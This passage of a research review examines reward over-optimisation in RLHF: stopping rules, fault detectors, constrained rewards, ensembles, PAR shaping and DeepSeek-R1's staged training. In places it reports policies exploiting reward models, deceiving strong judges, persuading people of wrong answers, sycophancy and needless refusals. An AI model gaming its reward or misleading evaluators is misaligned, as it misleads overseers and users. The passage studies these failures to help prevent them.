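| Average | 39.01% | 46.32% | 47.01% | 47.15% |

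Stopping on information gain used no held-out answers and recovered about 90 per cent of the accuracy lost by training to the end. Validation stopping recovered 98 per cent and was at least as good in every run. The information-gain rule ended training after 6.3 rounds on average. Validation stopping returned checkpoints from round 7.7 on average, but needed two more rounds to confirm each peak. A developer with checkable problems should use them for validation, unless computing time matters more than the last point of accuracy.

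When the team matched answer lengths between rounds and standardised the formatting, the rule chose the same stopping round in 93 per cent of trials, so the signal did not depend only on superficial changes in the text. The rule was less reliable when the task changed. In a run that switched from mathematics to programming, the alarm came two rounds after accuracy peaked, because the small model had been fitted only to mathematics data. Refitting it on the first round of programming data moved the alarm to one round before the peak.

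These results may not carry over to RLHF, because the experiments did not use a learned reward model. Information gain measures the novelty of the text but not its quality. A policy finding a new way to exploit its reward model may produce a lot of new text, which would keep the gain high and let the run continue. The gain might not fall until the policy had settled on the exploit.

### The labels behind the evidence

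The evidence for MOP and energy loss comes largely from GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 read a prompt and an answer and judged whether the answer was heavily repetitive, refused needlessly on safety grounds, or included extensive material unrelated to the question. Miao, Ding and colleagues say this method stays close to human standards, and cite the energy-loss paper in support.

Even perfect labels of this kind would miss many faults, because GPT-4's prompt did not cover false claims, flattery or misleading arguments. Wen and colleagues' policies became better at persuading people of wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues' policies learned to deceive strong judges. Both failures can occur without repetition, refusal or irrelevant text.

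Testing a detector against incomplete labels can also make it look better than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are repetitive and another 100 contain invented evidence. GPT-4 labels only the repetitive ones as faulty, and the detector flags the same 100. Judged by GPT-4's labels, the detector made no errors, although it missed half of the bad answers. If it had also flagged the 100 answers with invented evidence, the test would have counted those flags as false alarms.

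GPT-4 also produced the win rates in the MOP early-stopping test, so they aren't an independent check on its labels. Wang, Li and colleagues avoided this by using problems with known answers, but their evidence covers only mathematics and some programming. All three projects used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results are limited evidence of whether the same patterns appear in much larger policies.

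The two detector papers have six authors each and share five of them, so neither independently replicates the other. Wang, Li and colleagues, a separate group, tested entropy, repetition and reward variance rather than MOP or energy loss. A convincing replication would come from another group and use human labels, larger policies and faults that the detector's designers had not seen. The GPT-4o update would be a demanding test case because its main fault was sycophancy, which none of the three labelling criteria describes.

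## 2023 onwards: stopping early or changing the reward

Stopping rules and detectors leave the reward unchanged and limit how long a policy trains on it. Since 2023, several research groups have tried changing the reward instead, so that the policy can train longer without its answers getting worse.

### What early stopping gives up

Early stopping is easy to add to a run. It requires only saved checkpoints and a validation measure, and it works with any reward model or training algorithm. Its cost depends on how the checkpoints are scored, and an automated judge costs far less than human raters. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call early stopping simple but expensive because they have in mind collecting new human ratings throughout training.

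The main objection to early stopping is that it leaves the reward's flaws in place. It can select the best checkpoint of a run, but a better reward might have produced a better policy. In Gao and colleagues' formula, for example, the gold gain peaks at 1.79 when α = 1 and β = 0.4. If a better reward lowers β to 0.35, the peak rises to 2.24, which no checkpoint from the first run can match.

Choosing when to stop is also difficult when a developer adds several rewards together, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Suppose the helpfulness reward stops being a useful guide at step 400 and the safety reward at step 1,000. Stopping at step 400 misses some safety gains, while stopping at step 1,000 over-optimises helpfulness for 600 steps. Moskovitz and colleagues add that the best weights for the rewards depend on how long the run will last.

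Even with a single reward, scores on different benchmarks can peak at different times, so a developer choosing when to stop has to decide which ability matters most. Ivison and colleagues continued one of their best PPO runs for three passes through the prompts. The policy did best on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, after about 500 steps, halfway through the first pass. Its GSM8K score peaked at the end of that pass, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising throughout the run.

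### Holding each reward at its peak

Moskovitz and colleagues define a reward's proxy point as the value at which the reward stops being useful. Their method finds this point for each reward, then trains a policy to reach it and stay there.

They tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the reply matches the original line, counting synonyms as matches. The other is 1 if a classifier assigns the reply the same intent as the original, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

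They found the proxy points in four steps:

1. They trained five policies on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, without a KL penalty.
2. During each run, they recorded both rewards and a separate evaluation score, which they treated as the truth.
3. They fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two rewards.
4. They took the highest point of the surface, ignoring regions with little data.

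That point was a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. It differed from the peaks of the separate runs because the two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. Policies trained towards the joint point did better than those trained towards the separate peaks.

The most successful version of the method turns the usual objective round. It keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point:

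minimise KL(policy ‖ reference policy), subject to METEOR = 0.23 and intent = 0.48

Each reward has a weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, which training adjusts as it goes:

new weight = old weight + step size × (target − current reward)

While a reward is below its target, its weight grows, and training puts more emphasis on raising it. If the reward overshoots the target, its weight shrinks and can become negative, in which case training favors lowering the reward.

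This version scored higher in evaluation than ordinary PPO, even though the team had chosen PPO's fixed weights from ten trial runs. It was also more stable when the team trained both for three times as long. A looser version, which required each reward only to reach its target, did almost as well, although its intent score continued past the target. Another version maximised the rewards below a cap, but training was less stable and the results were worse.

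The targets have to be accurate. When the team set them 10 per cent too low, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. Targets 10 per cent too high led to over-optimisation.

The experiment's evaluation score averaged six automatic measures of word overlap and variety. The team chose them because the average fell when either reward went too high, and did not intend the score to represent human preferences. The results are therefore good evidence that constraints can hold a small model near a known peak in this score, but not that people would prefer its answers.

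Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that finding the peak still requires a trusted evaluation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single reward based on a language model and finds the proxy point by scoring unpenalised PPO runs with a gold reward model.

A developer with a single reward and a trusted score could keep the checkpoint that scores highest. Constraints are more useful with several rewards, because they can steer the policy to a combination of rewards that no earlier run reached.

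Measuring the proxy point in unpenalised runs may also give the wrong value. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. If that holds here, a constrained policy will reach its target proxy score at a lower KL divergence and may stop before the true peak.

To avoid the preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for the targets during training. The policy trains towards one set of targets, the evaluation scores the result, and a search procedure picks the next set. A single run did well and used much less computing in total. However, few combinations of targets were achievable in this task, so one of the initial guesses may already have been reasonable. Because the search uses the evaluation score to steer training, the developer also needs a different measure for the final test.

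### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. If an answer exploits a fault in only one of them, the others will disagree, and the developer can reduce the reward accordingly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using three ways to combine the scores:

mean reward = average score

worst-case reward = lowest score

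uncertainty-weighted reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

The constant λ sets the penalty for disagreement. In the invented example below, λ is 0.5, the value that worked best in the team's best-of-n experiments.

| | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6 | 2.80 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| Moderately good for all | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.50 |

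The mean favours the exploit, while the other two rules favour the answer that all five models like.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's simulation with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the data order and the random starting values of the layer that produces the score. In some experiments they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to simulate disagreement among annotators.

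With best-of-n sampling, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rewards showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. The mean still over-optimised when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average result from a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. (The paper's abstract gives the larger figure as 70 per cent.)

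PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, both cautious rewards from the ensemble reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, 0.2, which made the final policy significantly worse.

In 2024, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward exploitation but do not eliminate it. Fu and colleagues also note that errors shared by the models can persist. Coste's five models learned from the same labels and started from the same pretrained model, so they probably share any bias in the labels or the pretrained model, as Anthropic's two preference models did. If all five models overrate a response for the same reason, the lowest score is still too high, and penalising disagreement has little effect because the models mostly agree.

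Ensembles also use up reward models that could have served as validators, so a developer who builds one should hold a model back.

### A reward that levels off

Reward shaping changes how much a given score is worth to the policy, without retraining the reward model. Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score r with

training reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the reference policy's answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the result is the probability that the policy's answer is the better of the two, according to the reward model. By default, the team averaged the result over ten reference answers, but one worked about as well.

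The training reward can never exceed 1, and it rises more and more slowly as the policy's lead grows.

| Lead over the reference answer | Training reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Late in a run, the policy therefore gains little from very high scores. The team set the KL penalty coefficient at 0.005. At that value, one more point offsets the penalty on up to 46 nats of KL divergence at the start of training, but only about 0.3 nats when the policy's lead is 6 points. With the raw score, a point offsets the penalty on 200 nats throughout.

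Very high scores are also the least reliable. Fu and colleagues used the reward model to estimate the probability that the policy's answer was better, then compared those estimates with win rates from a judge, DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed at first, but the relationship weakened once the estimate passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a reward lead of only 1.4 points.

Limiting the reward also helps PPO's critic, a second network that predicts how much reward an answer will earn so that PPO can tell which answers did better than expected. Large raw rewards made the critic's training unstable, while PAR kept the critic's loss smaller and steadier. The paper also proves that the variance of the total reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With the paper's setting of γ = 0.999, that limit is a million, so the training curves are much stronger evidence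 than the proof.

In the main comparison, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for one pass over about 33,000 examples. The judge then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Change to the reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | None | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN | Reward model separates quality from length | 0.0% | 3,672 |
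| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Minmax | Rescales scores by the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | Applies the formula above | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The starting model's answers averaged 899 in length. ODIN aims to stop a policy from earning reward through length, but its policy wrote the longest answers in the table. During a second pass of training, the win rates of WARM and Minmax fell, while PAR's stayed high.

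These results are from the end of training, after ordinary PPO had ruined its policy. A developer using early stopping would have kept an earlier checkpoint. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the developer does not have to choose the stopping point as precisely.

Results also varied with the model and algorithm. With PPO, PAR prevented a collapse on Gemma 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but it helped less with GRPO. When GRPO trained Llama 3.1 8B on the raw reward, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent while the proxy reward rose. The win rate and proxy reward also diverged with PAR, but the win rate ended near 62 per cent. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO ended with a slightly higher win rate using the raw reward than using PAR, at 84 per cent against 81.

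Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps GRPO less because GRPO has no critic to stabilise. GRPO may also weaken PAR's effect by dividing the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt by their standard deviation. If three answers score 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference, PAR shrinks the differences between them to less than 0.01, but GRPO enlarges them again. The best answer ends up 1.00 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.22 without PAR.

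The team proposes stopping when the training reward levels off, because its policies still had high win rates at that point. This requires fewer evaluations, but a bounded reward must eventually level off whether the answers are good or bad. The plateau shows only that the reward model scores the policy as almost certainly improved.

### Whether a better reward model removes the need to stop

With an accurate enough reward model, a developer might hope to train for as long as the score kept rising. Ivison and colleagues tested how much a better reward model helps the policy. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, or on a larger mixture of data. They used each one to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts.

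| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best-of-16 | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 |

The last column shows the policy's average score on 11 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding, safety and instruction following. Training the smaller reward model on the mixture raised its RewardBench score by 18.8 points, but the resulting policy scored 0.6 points lower. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. Best-of-16 gains predicted policy performance somewhat better, since the reward model with the largest gain also produced the best policy.

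Part of the explanation is that safety accounted for 7.5 points of the reward model's 18.8-point gain, judging by the published scores for each category. The policy already scored 91.8 on safety before PPO, so it had little left to gain there. The policies' average scores also differ by only 1.2 points, and the runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models used a weaker KL penalty. The comparison is better evidence that a large benchmark gain may not improve the policy than that it makes the policy worse.

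Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so two reward models with the same accuracy can lead to very different training runs. Suppose both are 100 per cent accurate, but one scores a good answer 0.1 points above a bad one and the other scores it 3 points above. At β = 0.1, full optimisation against the first model multiplies the odds of the good answer over the bad one by about 2.7. Against the second, it multiplies them by about 10 trillion.

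More recent experiments also give little reason to rely on a fixed test. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 study, small judges that agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree produced very different policies. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, two methods that changed how the reward model was trained, ODIN and one other, both ended with a win rate of zero.

Larger reward models tolerate more optimisation. Ivison and colleagues found that weakening the KL penalty made policies trained against the 13-billion-parameter model much worse overall, while the 70-billion-parameter model worked best with a weaker penalty. This agrees with Gao's simulation. But the three-pass run whose IFEval and GSM8K scores fell also used the 70-billion-parameter model, so a larger reward model does not remove the need to stop early.

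In these experiments, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was highest at the weakest KL penalty shown, even though GSM8K accuracy had dropped there. Ivison and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 labelled the reward models' training data and also judges AlpacaEval. A developer who used only that win rate would have concluded that neither reward model needed a stronger penalty.

### Limiting preference rewards in advance

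Before a training run, a developer can also decide how much of it will use a learned reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

Most of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used rules instead of a reward model. For example, a program checked a mathematical answer against the known solution or ran the code the policy had written. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes two reinforcement learning stages with a round of supervised fine-tuning between them. The first used only rules, covering accuracy, format and consistent use of one language. The second added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, but only in its last part.

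*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the policy exploited the helpfulness reward model, and includes a plot showing how performance on complex reasoning can suffer as a result. DeepSeek put the preference rewards last, which left the policy less time to find such exploits. For similar reasons, Amazon's Rufus-Air team made RLHF the last of its eight training stages in 2026.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the report, gives benchmark scores before and after the second stage.

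| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| C-SimpleQA (factual questions in Chinese) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The stage greatly improved scores on the two benchmarks that use a language model as judge, and scores in mathematics and programming did not fall. But the policy was still training on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards, which could have offset any damage from the preference rewards. The table also has no results for shorter or longer preference training, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek chose the best limit.

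A limit set in advance needs no monitoring during the run, but the developer has to choose it, usually based on when an earlier run began to decline. That point may move when the reward model, learning rate or prompts change. Comparing a few checkpoints saved on either side of the limit would show whether it still fits.

A step limit based on reasoning tests might also be too high if the reward model gives high scores to faults that those tests don't measure, such as flattery.
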